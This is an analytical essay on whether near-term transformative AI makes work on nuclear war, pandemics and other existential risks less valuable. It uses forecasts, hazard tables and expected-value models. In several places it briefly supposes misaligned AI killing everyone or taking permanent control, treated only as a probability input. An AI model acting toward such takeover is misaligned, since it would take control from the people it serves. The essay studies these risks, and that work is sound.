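# Does Imminent Transformative AI Make Work on Other Existential Risks Less Valuable?

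## The argument and the terms it uses

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They are usually taken to include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence. A fairly small number of foundations, charities and university centres pay for work on these risks. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. Over the past several years, many of those members have shifted their focus to AI. Some now argue that the other risks deserve much less money and labour, because transformative AI is close and will determine most of what happens to humanity in the long run.

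People who accept this face awkward decisions. For example, a researcher who has spent ten years on nuclear policy might now expect transformative AI within the next ten. She is halfway through a proposal for a treaty to limit a class of missile, which might take eight years to negotiate. She could finish the proposal, drop it for work that would have an effect sooner, or leave the field for AI policy. A donor who supports her has the same choices about what to fund, and he can also invest his money and wait.

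### Basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an introduction from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, draws the same comparison and adds that the AI revolution might take decades or less, whereas the earlier ones took centuries or millennia. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. 80,000 Hours uses "AGI" for systems that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones, and thinks it plausible that companies will build them within a decade. A company could own such a system for years before it changed farms, armies or hospitals.

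An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Strictly speaking, it is a probability distribution, since someone whose best guess is 2034 usually also gives some chance to 2028 and 2060. The AI transition is the period in which companies develop transformative AI, the technology spreads, and its effects on society settle.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity or disables civilisation, whether or not recovery is possible. The term is wider than "existential risk", and the difference matters particularly for nuclear war, which could kill billions and still leave enough people to rebuild. Supporters of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of our time, disagree about how much such a war should count. Some give it little weight unless it kills everyone. Others reply that humanity could survive a collapse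 and still lose its long-term prospects, and that even if it recovered fully, the war would change who builds AI, when, and under what conditions.

### Three versions of the argument

Researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how donors should choose between causes, have separated three versions of the argument.

In the first, AI goes well. Developers build systems that are far more able than people and are aligned, meaning they do what humans want, and these systems then solve the other problems. The natural policy is deferral, which means postponing work on a risk in the expectation that AI will later do it better or more cheaply. There seems little point in paying someone to study volcanic plumes for five years if a machine could do the same work in an afternoon in 2032.

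This argument is most persuasive for research and least persuasive where the obstacle is political. Drugs that control HIV exist, yet American political decisions have taken away much of the money and staff that delivered them to patients. Nuclear arsenals are an even harder case, because governments keep them in response to their rivals' arsenals, and those rivals will have AI too. Even a purely technical solution takes hardware, energy, permits and time to put into use. Rethink Priorities has proposed a test for judging which projects AI could carry all the way from invention to use. The same reasoning might also justify delaying work on AI itself. If future AI will do everything better, it will do AI policy research better, so that work could wait too. There is a good reason not to delay alignment research, since someone must align the systems before anyone can rely on them, but that reason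 doesn't apply to much other work on AI.

The second version starts from the opposite outcome, in which misaligned AI kills everyone or takes control permanently, so neither the missile treaty nor the vaccine stockpile makes a lasting difference. If the probability of this outcome is *p*, benefits that would arrive after the disaster keep a share 1 − *p* of their value, and benefits that arrive before it keep all of theirs. A *p* of 10% reduces the value of the later benefits by only a tenth, so the argument justifies discounting most of their value only if *p* is high, such as 90%.

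Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a view close to this one. They judge that an American child born today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school, in *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still call nuclear war and bioterrorism real threats and say that nobody should ignore them. They single out AI because companies are spending enormous sums to make it more capable, while nobody invests tens of billions of dollars in creating superviruses. That is a reason to think AI is more urgent, but it doesn't show that biosecurity has become pointless.

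The third version is that AI will change economies, governments and technology so much, and so unpredictably, that today's plans will probably not fit the world that follows. Its conclusion is that it is better to save money, keep options open and act once things have settled. This version does not depend on whether AI turns out well or badly.

Waiting can be worth something even when good and bad surprises are equally likely, because a person who waits can choose after seeing which one came. This weakens the reply that, if nobody knows whether AI will make a given problem better or worse, the possibilities cancel and the present plan is still the best guess. A stronger reply is that some work can't wait. A donor can invest his money and spend it in 2035, but he can only reduce the risk of a nuclear war in 2029 before then. Fields also lose expertise when their funding stops. People who understand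 missile warning systems, for example, find other jobs, and few of them come back.

### The common structure

The three versions share a basic structure, which Rethink Priorities sets out as a chain of premises. In the terms above, the premises are as follows.

1. The value of the long-term future passes through the AI transition, and work on other problems has little effect on that future by any other route.
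2. So the only work that matters much is work that makes the AI transition go better.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as alignment research and AI governance, makes the transition go better.

It follows that only direct work on AI is worth doing.

Premise 1 assumes that humanity is sure to reach the transition and that it will be something close to a single event. Both assumptions are open to doubt. A war that destroyed civilisation in 2029 could prevent the transition and would shape the long-term future without AI. People have also wrongly predicted a single decisive event before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, the century would end in one of three ways: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a world government with a monopoly on the major weapons. None of the three happened, and ordinary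 diplomacy and conventional arms continued to matter throughout the century. His failed prediction doesn't refute one about a different technology, but it suggests leaving some probability for a transition in which many things carry on.

The step to premise 2 also assumes that only the long-term future matters, which a donor who cares about people alive now can reject.

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. Pathogen surveillance, and the international agreements that go with it, could help in an AI crisis that required governments to act together. Preventing a war between nuclear powers would plausibly help a great deal with an orderly transition. Direct work on AI does not automatically help, either. People worried about AI founded and funded some of the companies now racing to build it, and may have made the danger arrive sooner.

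Without premise 3, the argument supports only redirecting work on other risks, not abandoning it. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* takes this position. It argues that AI is likely to reshape the world within 10 to 15 years and that every field should plan for this, but it explicitly denies that everyone should move to AI safety. A commenter on the piece described how priorities might change. Climate work would shift from cutting emissions to adapting to disasters possible in the next couple of decades. Nuclear and pandemic work would remain roughly as important as it is now, since AI probably makes both dangers worse, but would move away from slow projects such as major arsenal reductions and towards preventing war in the near term, detecting outbreaks early, and building resilience.

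### Undercutting and outweighing

All three versions are claims about undercutting, in which AI removes the value that a piece of work would otherwise have had. A claim about outweighing is different but leads to much the same advice. Work on nuclear war might keep all its value and still be the wrong choice because work on AI is worth more.

One commenter on the Rethink Priorities analysis agreed that plenty of other work is about as valuable as it ever was, but called the point irrelevant. He thought the main case for working on AI had always been that AI is a very big deal, and that if other projects are almost always outweighed, nobody needs to know whether they are also undercut. Hayley Clatterbuck, replying for Rethink Priorities, agreed that for someone who thinks other projects are never undercut and always outweighed, undercutting "doesn't seem like an important question at all",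 but she doubted that other projects are always outweighed.

She was doubtful partly because AI can raise the value of other work. Her best example is controls on the ingredients of biological weapons. These controls are currently a good but not a great investment, because what would-be attackers mainly lack is knowledge. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the obstacle, and controlling them matters much more. The commenter was sceptical that this happens often, because a project that looked excellent before anyone considered AI will not generally look better afterwards.

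The commenter's logic is right. A donor with one more dollar to give needs a ranking, and showing that nuclear work has kept its value does not show that it ranks first. But "AI is a very big deal" does not provide a ranking either. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war. People usually cite a hundredfold gap like this to argue that AI outweighs the other risks, but it compares only the sizes of the two problems, and the donor needs to compare what the next dollar would do about each.

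Whether imminent transformative AI makes work on other existential risks less valuable depends partly on neglectedness, meaning how little money and labour a problem receives relative to its importance, and on diminishing returns, the tendency of each further dollar or worker in a field to achieve less than the one before. AI is still neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. But AI might not remain neglected if it absorbed most of the money and talent from neighbouring fields.

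The size of the undercutting effect is then one of the numbers in the comparison. Another commenter proposed a moderate version of the argument, in which transformative AI removes perhaps 50–90% of the expected value of other work. Suppose a nuclear project would have done twelve units of good per dollar in a world without AI, and the best available AI project does four. After a 50% loss, the nuclear project still does six units and remains the better choice, but after a 90% loss it does only 1.2, and the donor should switch to the AI project. The commenter gave no calculation for the range, which is wide enough to support either decision.

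Clatterbuck agreed that the chance of AI solving a problem can take "chunks" out of a project's expected value. But she would not adopt a standard discount, because AI may also worsen a problem or raise the stakes of decisions made now, which could raise that value. Her position implies estimating the discount separately for each project. This takes more work, but it seems hard to avoid when AI could either raise or lower a project's value.

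### How soon

Every version of the argument is stronger the nearer transformative AI is, and published forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they predict different events. Few of them predict when transformative AI itself will arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes the time until some system has a particular ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

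The shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The group now revises its estimates every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focused on the automation of programming. By November, the focus had shifted to the automation of AI research in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a much wider range of possible dates for a milestone closer to ordinary office work.

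| Source | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder: an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Left unclear at the time | Medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Brendan Halstead) |
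| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | As above | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *My AI Opinions* | AGI: intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

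The November revision was abrupt. In August the AI Futures Project had judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the speed in its 2027 scenario. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which would put events five months ahead of the scenario. Under their most aggressive model three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

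The forecast therefore depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters published in a hurry and admit there may be modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations of other trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

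Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the whole approach. He compares the forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's measurements. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he thinks has not published enough detail. The November forecast relies on Anthropic more than on any other company, so the two sides partly describe different companies, and both could be right about their own.

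These dates need two adjustments before anyone applies them to nuclear war or pandemics. First, the short forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though the forecasters themselves are calling for a pause. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of a deliberate slowdown, which moves it later. Second, abilities take time to spread. *My AI Opinions* treats this separately, as a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to spread to a comparable extent.

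This much disagreement is an obvious reason to hedge, which means keeping some resources on work that would be useful if the favoured AI timeline is wrong. thezvi, who takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, rejects plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if events take longer.

### Three windows

The relevant period for work on other risks is the exposure window, the time between now and when transformative AI would end or transform a given risk. This window can be much longer than a timeline for AI research, because automating a company's laboratory does not immediately remove missiles from their silos. It can also differ between risks.

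Windows of 5, 15 and 50 years cover most of the range. A five-year window, to the end of 2031, fits the November forecast followed by rapid diffusion. A 15-year window fits AGI around 2034 and a diffusion gap of about seven years. A 50-year window would require a long technical stall, a lasting international pause, or a risk that is largely unaffected by AI.

The chance of a given catastrophe during the window depends on the window's length and the annual hazard, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year. If the hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. The table uses a hazard of 1% to keep the arithmetic simple, not as an estimate of any real risk. The last column is for a project that takes four years to start reducing the risk.

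| Exposure window | Chance of at least one catastrophe at 1% a year | Years of benefit from a project with a four-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 1 |
| 15 years | 14.0% | 11 |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 46 |

Shortening the window from fifty years to five cuts the danger by a factor of about eight, but it cuts the useful life of the slow project by a factor of 46. The researcher's missile treaty would take eight years to negotiate, so it would provide no benefit within the five-year window and seven years of benefit within the fifteen-year one.

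## Nuclear war before transformative AI: an expected-value calculation

Will Aldred, who has worked on nuclear risk, applied this formula to nuclear war, assuming a 0.5% chance of war each year. If transformative AI is 50 years away, the chance of a nuclear conflict before it arrives is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%. If it is 15 years away, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995^15, or 7%. The formula gives 2.5% for the five-year window. Aldred concluded that shorter timelines make direct work on nuclear risk less important, and that the same holds for engineered pandemics, asteroids and the other risks.

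The calculation assumes that the years are independent, so a peaceful 2027 is no evidence about whether nuclear war will occur in 2028. It also assumes that the annual risk stays constant and that nuclear weapons no longer matter in the same way once transformative AI arrives.

The assumption that each year's risk is independent matters little. Suppose instead that the annual risk of war is fixed but unknown, with even odds that it is 0.05% or 0.95%. The average is still 0.5%, but each year of peace is now evidence for the lower figure. The chance of a war within 50 years falls only from 22% to 20%, and the chance within 15 years barely changes.

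Assuming a constant hazard is a more serious simplification, because nuclear danger comes in bursts. John F. Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. In 2022, US agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists both episodes. Someone who expects transformative AI by the end of 2031 needs to estimate the hazard over the next five years, and an average over many decades is a poor guide to it.

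The next few years may be more dangerous than average. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts. The median expert saw a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI may add to the danger by speeding up escalation in a crisis. If the risk is concentrated in the near future, cutting the window from 50 years to five reduces the total risk by less than the factor of nine in Aldred's formula.

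### Estimates of the annual hazard

Published estimates run from about 0.05% to 2.2% a year. Much of the spread arises because they concern different events.

The highest figures are for any hostile use of a nuclear weapon. In Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of security experts, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%. Rethink Priorities, in *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, used historical evidence, expert views and forecasts to estimate a 1.1% annual chance of nuclear war. A sceptical essay, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, starts from a Metaculus forecast of a 29% chance of a detonation in war before 2050. That is 1.3% a year, very close to the historical rate of one year with nuclear attacks out of 79.

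The figures for very large wars are much lower. Williams and colleagues asked how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while the median in a sample of the American public was 10%. Toby Ord estimated about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

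| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* | Any detonation as an act of war | 1.3% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Rethink Priorities | War between the US and Russia | 0.38% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |
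| Ord's interview | Full-scale nuclear war | about 0.05% |

Aldred's 0.5% is therefore low for nuclear conflict of any size and high for the kind of war that could threaten civilisation.

More debate may not narrow the range. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other about nuclear war, AI and other threats. Although they had incentives to share their best arguments, neither side materially changed the other's mind. The absence of a nuclear attack in the ten years after the Lugar survey doesn't settle the matter either, because a 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of no attack.

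### Whether the damage would be permanent

For a longtermist, the value of preventing a nuclear war depends heavily on whether humanity would recover from it. Ord puts the chance *c* that a nuclear war would permanently ruin humanity's prospects at 2%. Multiplying *c* by his 5% chance of a full-scale war gives the one-in-a-thousand existential risk from nuclear war in *The Precipice*.

Ord had expected a higher number when he began the book. The main known route to extinction is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities darkens and cools the planet. Ord found this plausible and very severe, but the scientists who now work on it told him they don't see how it could kill everyone, although Carl Sagan once thought it could. Extinction is especially hard to explain in New Zealand and south-eastern Australia. They are coastal, so they can fish, and New Zealand at least is an unlikely target.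 They might be unable to buy microchips, but it is hard to see why industrial society there would end.

Ord keeps his 2% estimate mainly because nuclear war could have effects that nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, and other mechanisms could still be undiscovered. A future arms race might also produce arsenals many times larger than today's. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, denies that nuclear war is an existential risk at all but accepts that its consequences are highly uncertain.

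*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* tries to put a number on extinction alone. It multiplies three probabilities:

- 1.31% a year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war
- 4.22% that the world then cannot produce enough calories
- one in a million that such a shortage leads to extinction.

The product is about 5.5 in ten billion a year. The essay then takes the geometric mean of this and a much lower estimate based on deaths in past wars, getting about six in a trillion. It concludes that donors who want to reduce extinction risk should put their money into AI instead.

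The result depends mostly on the one-in-a-million estimate, which is very hard to defend to that degree of precision. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that the essay is right and gives 1% credence to Ord's view that a full-scale war would have a 2% chance of ruining humanity's prospects. That 1% alone contributes a one-in-5,000 chance, two hundred times the essay's figure. The essay discusses model error and argues that historical data make extinction through war astronomically unlikely. But wars before 1945 did not involve nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about an effect that only a large nuclear war would have.

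Extinction is also only part of *c*, because survivors might fail to rebuild. Ord reported that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%. He leaned towards recovery, because civilisation has arisen independently more than five times, and because the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans without causing even a regional collapse. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, pointed out that there has been only one industrial revolution. Nobody knows whether industry would come back if a war destroyed it everywhere.

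A recovered civilisation might also have worse values or institutions, which might shape the AI it later builds. The essay accepts this possibility but argues that anyone worried about which values last should work on AI directly. A comment on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* says that 80,000 Hours once used 30% for the loss of long-term potential. In an expected-value calculation, a certain loss of 30% of the future counts the same as a 30% chance of losing all of it, so 30% can serve as a high value of *c*.

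In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen for three reasons: Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the likelihood that arsenals would grow once the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons expired, and a collapse in funding for people working to reduce these dangers. He still knew of no scientific pathway by which a war fought with the arsenals of the time could cause extinction, but larger arsenals would weaken that reassurance. He gave no new number because his original estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that *The Precipice* had warned that the estimates were meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

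### Adding the danger from AI

Aldred's calculation leaves out what happens after transformative AI arrives. A fuller model has to include the possibility that AI goes badly, since preventing a nuclear war in 2029 does little for the long-term future if AI destroys humanity in 2032.

Let *V* be the value of a good long-term future. Humanity gets it only if no nuclear war ruins its prospects before AI arrives and AI does not then cause an existential catastrophe. With an annual hazard *h* and a window of *T* years, the chance of ruin by nuclear war is about *h·c·T*. Call the chance of an AI catastrophe, once the transition begins, *d*. The expected value of the future is then

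(1 − *h·c·T*) · (1 − *d*) · *V*.

Removing a fraction *r* of the nuclear risk raises the first factor and is worth *r·h·c·T*·(1 − *d*)·*V*. Removing the same fraction of the AI risk raises the second factor and is worth *r·d*·(1 − *h·c·T*)·*V*. Each kind of work has value only if the other catastrophe doesn't happen. Multiplying by *T* slightly overstates the nuclear risk over long windows, but in the most extreme case below it gives 7.5% instead of 7.2%.

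Ord's one in ten estimate of the risk from AI is the product of a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The model takes the arrival of AI as given, so his figure for *d* is 20%. A pessimist might say 50% and an optimist 5%, although Wiblin and Ord agreed that 95% confidence in a technology nobody has yet built is a strong claim.

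The table shows the value of removing a tenth of each risk when *V* is one million units, *h* is Aldred's 0.5% and *r* is 10%. AI has one column because its value barely depends on the window. Where it does vary, the first number is for a five-year window and the second is for a 50-year window.

| *c* | *d* | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 15 years | Nuclear, 50 years | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
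| 0.1% | 5% | 2 | 7 | 24 | about 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 2 | 6 | 20 | about 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 4 | 13 | about 50,000 |
| 2% | 5% | 48 | 143 | 475 | 4,998 to 4,975 |
| 2% | 20% | 40 | 120 | 400 | 19,990 to 19,900 |
| 2% | 50% | 25 | 75 | 250 | 49,975 to 49,750 |
| 30% | 5% | 713 | 2,138 | 7,125 | 4,963 to 4,625 |
| 30% | 20% | 600 | 1,800 | 6,000 | 19,850 to 18,500 |
| 30% | 50% | 375 | 1,125 | 3,750 | 49,625 to 46,250 |

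Nuclear work is worth more than AI work in only one case, where *c* is 30%, *d* is 5% and AI is 50 years away. With Ord's values for *c* and *d*, removing a tenth of the AI risk is worth 50 times as much as removing a tenth of the nuclear risk if AI is 50 years away, and 500 times as much if it is five years away.

Even these ratios understate the gap on Ord's view, because the table pairs his 2% with a nuclear hazard ten times his own. With his hazard of about 0.05% a year, the ratios rise to about 500 and 5,000. The hundredfold gap usually quoted from *The Precipice* is smaller because it counts a full century of nuclear danger and allows for a 50% chance that advanced AI doesn't arrive in that time. Anyone who accepts Ord's judgements but expects advanced AI within five years should think the gap is much wider.

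### Which input matters most

Shortening the window from 50 years to five divides the value of nuclear work by ten. Using the experts' estimate for a catastrophe as *h*, instead of the superforecasters', multiplies that value by about five. Raising *d* from 5% to 50% nearly halves the value of nuclear work and makes AI work ten times more valuable, so the value of nuclear work relative to AI work falls by a factor of 19.

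The largest effect comes from *c*. Raising it from 0.1% to 30% multiplies the value of nuclear work by 300, and the sceptical essay would put *c* far below 0.1%. Someone who shortened their window from 50 years to five but also raised *c* from 2% to 30% would value nuclear work more than before (600 units against 400, with *d* at 20%). People who debate nuclear priorities by debating AI timelines may therefore be focusing on the wrong number, because better evidence on whether civilisation would recover from a nuclear war could change the answer more than any plausible forecast of AI.

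The inputs may not be independent, though. If AI arrives within five years, there is less time to make it safe, so *d* is probably higher. With *c* at 2%, the value of nuclear work falls from 475 units to 25 if AI arrives in five years with a *d* of 50%, rather than in 50 years with a *d* of 5%.

All of these figures compare equal *fractions* of each risk, but a donor needs to know how much a given sum would reduce each one. Williams and colleagues give some idea of this for nuclear risk. The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and that spending $500 million to promote it would raise the chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. Multiplying the medians is crude, but it gives an expected risk reduction of 2.5%. The superforecasters' numbers give 1.2%.

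At 15 years, with Ord's *c* and *d* and Aldred's hazard, $500 million spent on AI would do as much good as the same sum spent on nuclear risk if it removed 0.015% of the AI risk. If *c* were 30%, it would have to remove 0.23%. Both reductions seem small for half a billion dollars. But the survey didn't cover what the same money would do for AI, and it is less clear that well-meant spending reduces the danger at all in AI than in crisis communications. The nuclear field is also short of money. According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation provided about 45% of the field's funding before withdrawing, so the first few million dollars might achieve more per dollar than the survey's average.

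The length of the window also affects *r*. The experts imagined governments deciding to implement each policy within about three years. If the network took three years to start working, it would miss three-fifths of a five-year window but only a fifth of a 15-year one. The table leaves out this delay, so it overstates the value of slow nuclear projects when AI is near.

### What happens after AI arrives

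Aldred's remaining assumption was that transformative AI would change the world so much that the calculation can stop when it arrives. Michael Aird, who has also researched nuclear risk, replied that this was at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely true.

His objection starts from the definition of transformative AI as a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Countries, religions, ideologies and political systems from before the industrial revolution lasted for decades or centuries after it. Some people who campaigned for democracy or the abolition of slavery before industrialisation improved the world after it, probably in ways they could have predicted, without influencing how industrialisation went. By analogy, if transformative AI arrived in 2050 and its effects had settled by 2060, work done today to improve how institutions make decisions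 might still be benefiting people in 2070. Aird added that knowing when and where the industrial revolution would happen could still have been very useful to those campaigners, because they could have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful.

The possibility that nuclear danger outlasts the arrival of AI matters a good deal when AI is expected soon. If AI arrives in five years, with a 50% chance that it ends the danger and a 50% chance that the danger continues unchanged until 50 years from now, the expected exposure is 27.5 years, more than five times the figure in Aldred's calculation. Even a 20% chance that the danger continues gives 14 years. The extra years add value only to work whose effects also last, so they raise the value of a durable treaty or a communications network much more than that of an effort to defuse one crisis.

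The historical analogy is limited because it includes only reforms that succeeded and lasted, so we can learn little from it about how many others the industrial revolution made irrelevant. AI might also change more than industrialisation did, since the definition of transformative AI sets only a minimum. Still, Aird's point matters if there is even a modest chance of continuity, and the definition alone can't rule that out.

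In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad points out that humanity is unlikely to survive for millions of years if extinction risk is high, unless the risk later falls. This is a problem for longtermists, who usually assume that *V* is astronomical because humanity might survive that long. Suppose each century is worth *v* and carries the same chance *k* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *k*)/*k*, which is four centuries' worth of value if *k* is 20% and nearly a thousand if *k* is 0.1%.

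Surprisingly, in this model, removing a fraction *r* of this century's risk is worth *r·v*, whatever the level of risk. A higher *k* means there is more risk to remove, but the future saved is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%, and even removing it altogether is worth no more than one century of human life.

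The value of reducing existential risk becomes astronomical only if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by a long period of very low risk. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming a risk of 20% a century during the perils. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% a century, the cut is worth 160 centuries. If the risk drops only to 1%, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perils last 50 centuries, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century, whichever of these levels the risk later drops to. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense for her to spend heavily on surviving it, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time she has.

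So the risk has to fall soon, and by a very large factor. Thorstad examines three arguments that this will happen and finds all of them too weak. One appeals to humanity's growing wisdom, but even uniting every country into a single actor would make the incentive to reduce existential risk at most about twenty times stronger, which is orders of magnitude too little. Another, from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. But his model assumes that societies spend their resources optimally, and it treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most of the feared risk comes from new technology.

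This is why people often invoke AI. A sufficiently capable and well-controlled AI could, in principle, monitor every laboratory and missile base, or put civilisation under a single authority able to manage its risks. It could do this within decades, so the perilous period would also be short. Thorstad mentions this argument, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but sets it aside as too large for his paper. His criticism therefore doesn't rule the argument out, but anyone who relies on it has to show that AI would keep risk extremely low for a very long time.

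His argument does not change which kind of work ranks higher in the table, because *V* multiplies both sides. But it shows that the length of the nuclear window and the size of *V* both depend partly on whether AI brings lasting safety. If it does, the window is short and the future is enormously valuable; otherwise, nuclear war remains a danger long after the transition, and the future that either kind of work protects is worth much less.

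## A nuclear war or pandemic during the AI transition

The last years before transformative AI may be much more dangerous than Aldred's assumption of a constant hazard implies, because governments will be reacting to very fast changes in technology and power. A war or severe pandemic in those years could also change who builds transformative AI and how carefully they do it.

### A shorter window with a higher hazard

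Suppose faster progress in AI cuts the time until transformative AI from 15 years to five. At Aldred's 0.5% a year, the chance of a nuclear war before then falls by about two-thirds. If the same progress also makes nuclear war ten times as likely each year, the chance roughly triples instead.

| Exposure window | Annual hazard | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.5% throughout | 7.2% |
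| 5 years | 0.5% throughout | 2.5% |
| 5 years | 0.5%, then 5% in the last year | 6.9% |
| 5 years | 0.5%, then 5% in the last two years | 11.1% |
| 5 years | 5% throughout | 22.6% |

A tenfold rise in the hazard therefore more than offsets shortening the window to a third of its length. Even one year at the higher rate almost makes up for the ten years lost.

The tenfold figure comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024). He suggests that someone who knew nothing else might think an "AI takeoff", a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, is as likely to cut the risk of war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Starting from Aldred's figure of 0.5% a year, the risk would become either 0.05% or 5%. The average is about 2.5%, five times Aldred's figure, so even this balanced guess is alarming. But the result depends on measuring the change in multiples.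 If the risk is as likely to rise by 0.4 percentage points as to fall by 0.4 points, the average stays at 0.5%. To show that the risk will rise, Cotton-Barratt needs reasons why AI would lead to war, and he takes them from the political scientist James Fearon.

### Why rapid progress could lead to war

Fearon's 1995 theory starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all. Oscar Delaney explains in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that war is so costly that both sides should prefer a settlement that divides the stakes roughly according to their strength. For example, if two equally strong states dispute something worth 100 units and a war would cost each of them 20, each expects to get 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Both therefore prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30.

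One reason they might fight anyway is a commitment problem. Suppose one of the states will have a weapon next year that gives it a 95% chance of winning. Its rival would then expect 5 − 20 = −15 units from a war, so the stronger state could take all 100 without a fight. The rival can foresee this, and it expects 30 units from fighting now but nothing from waiting. The stronger state would promise a fair share to avoid the attack, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it has the weapon.

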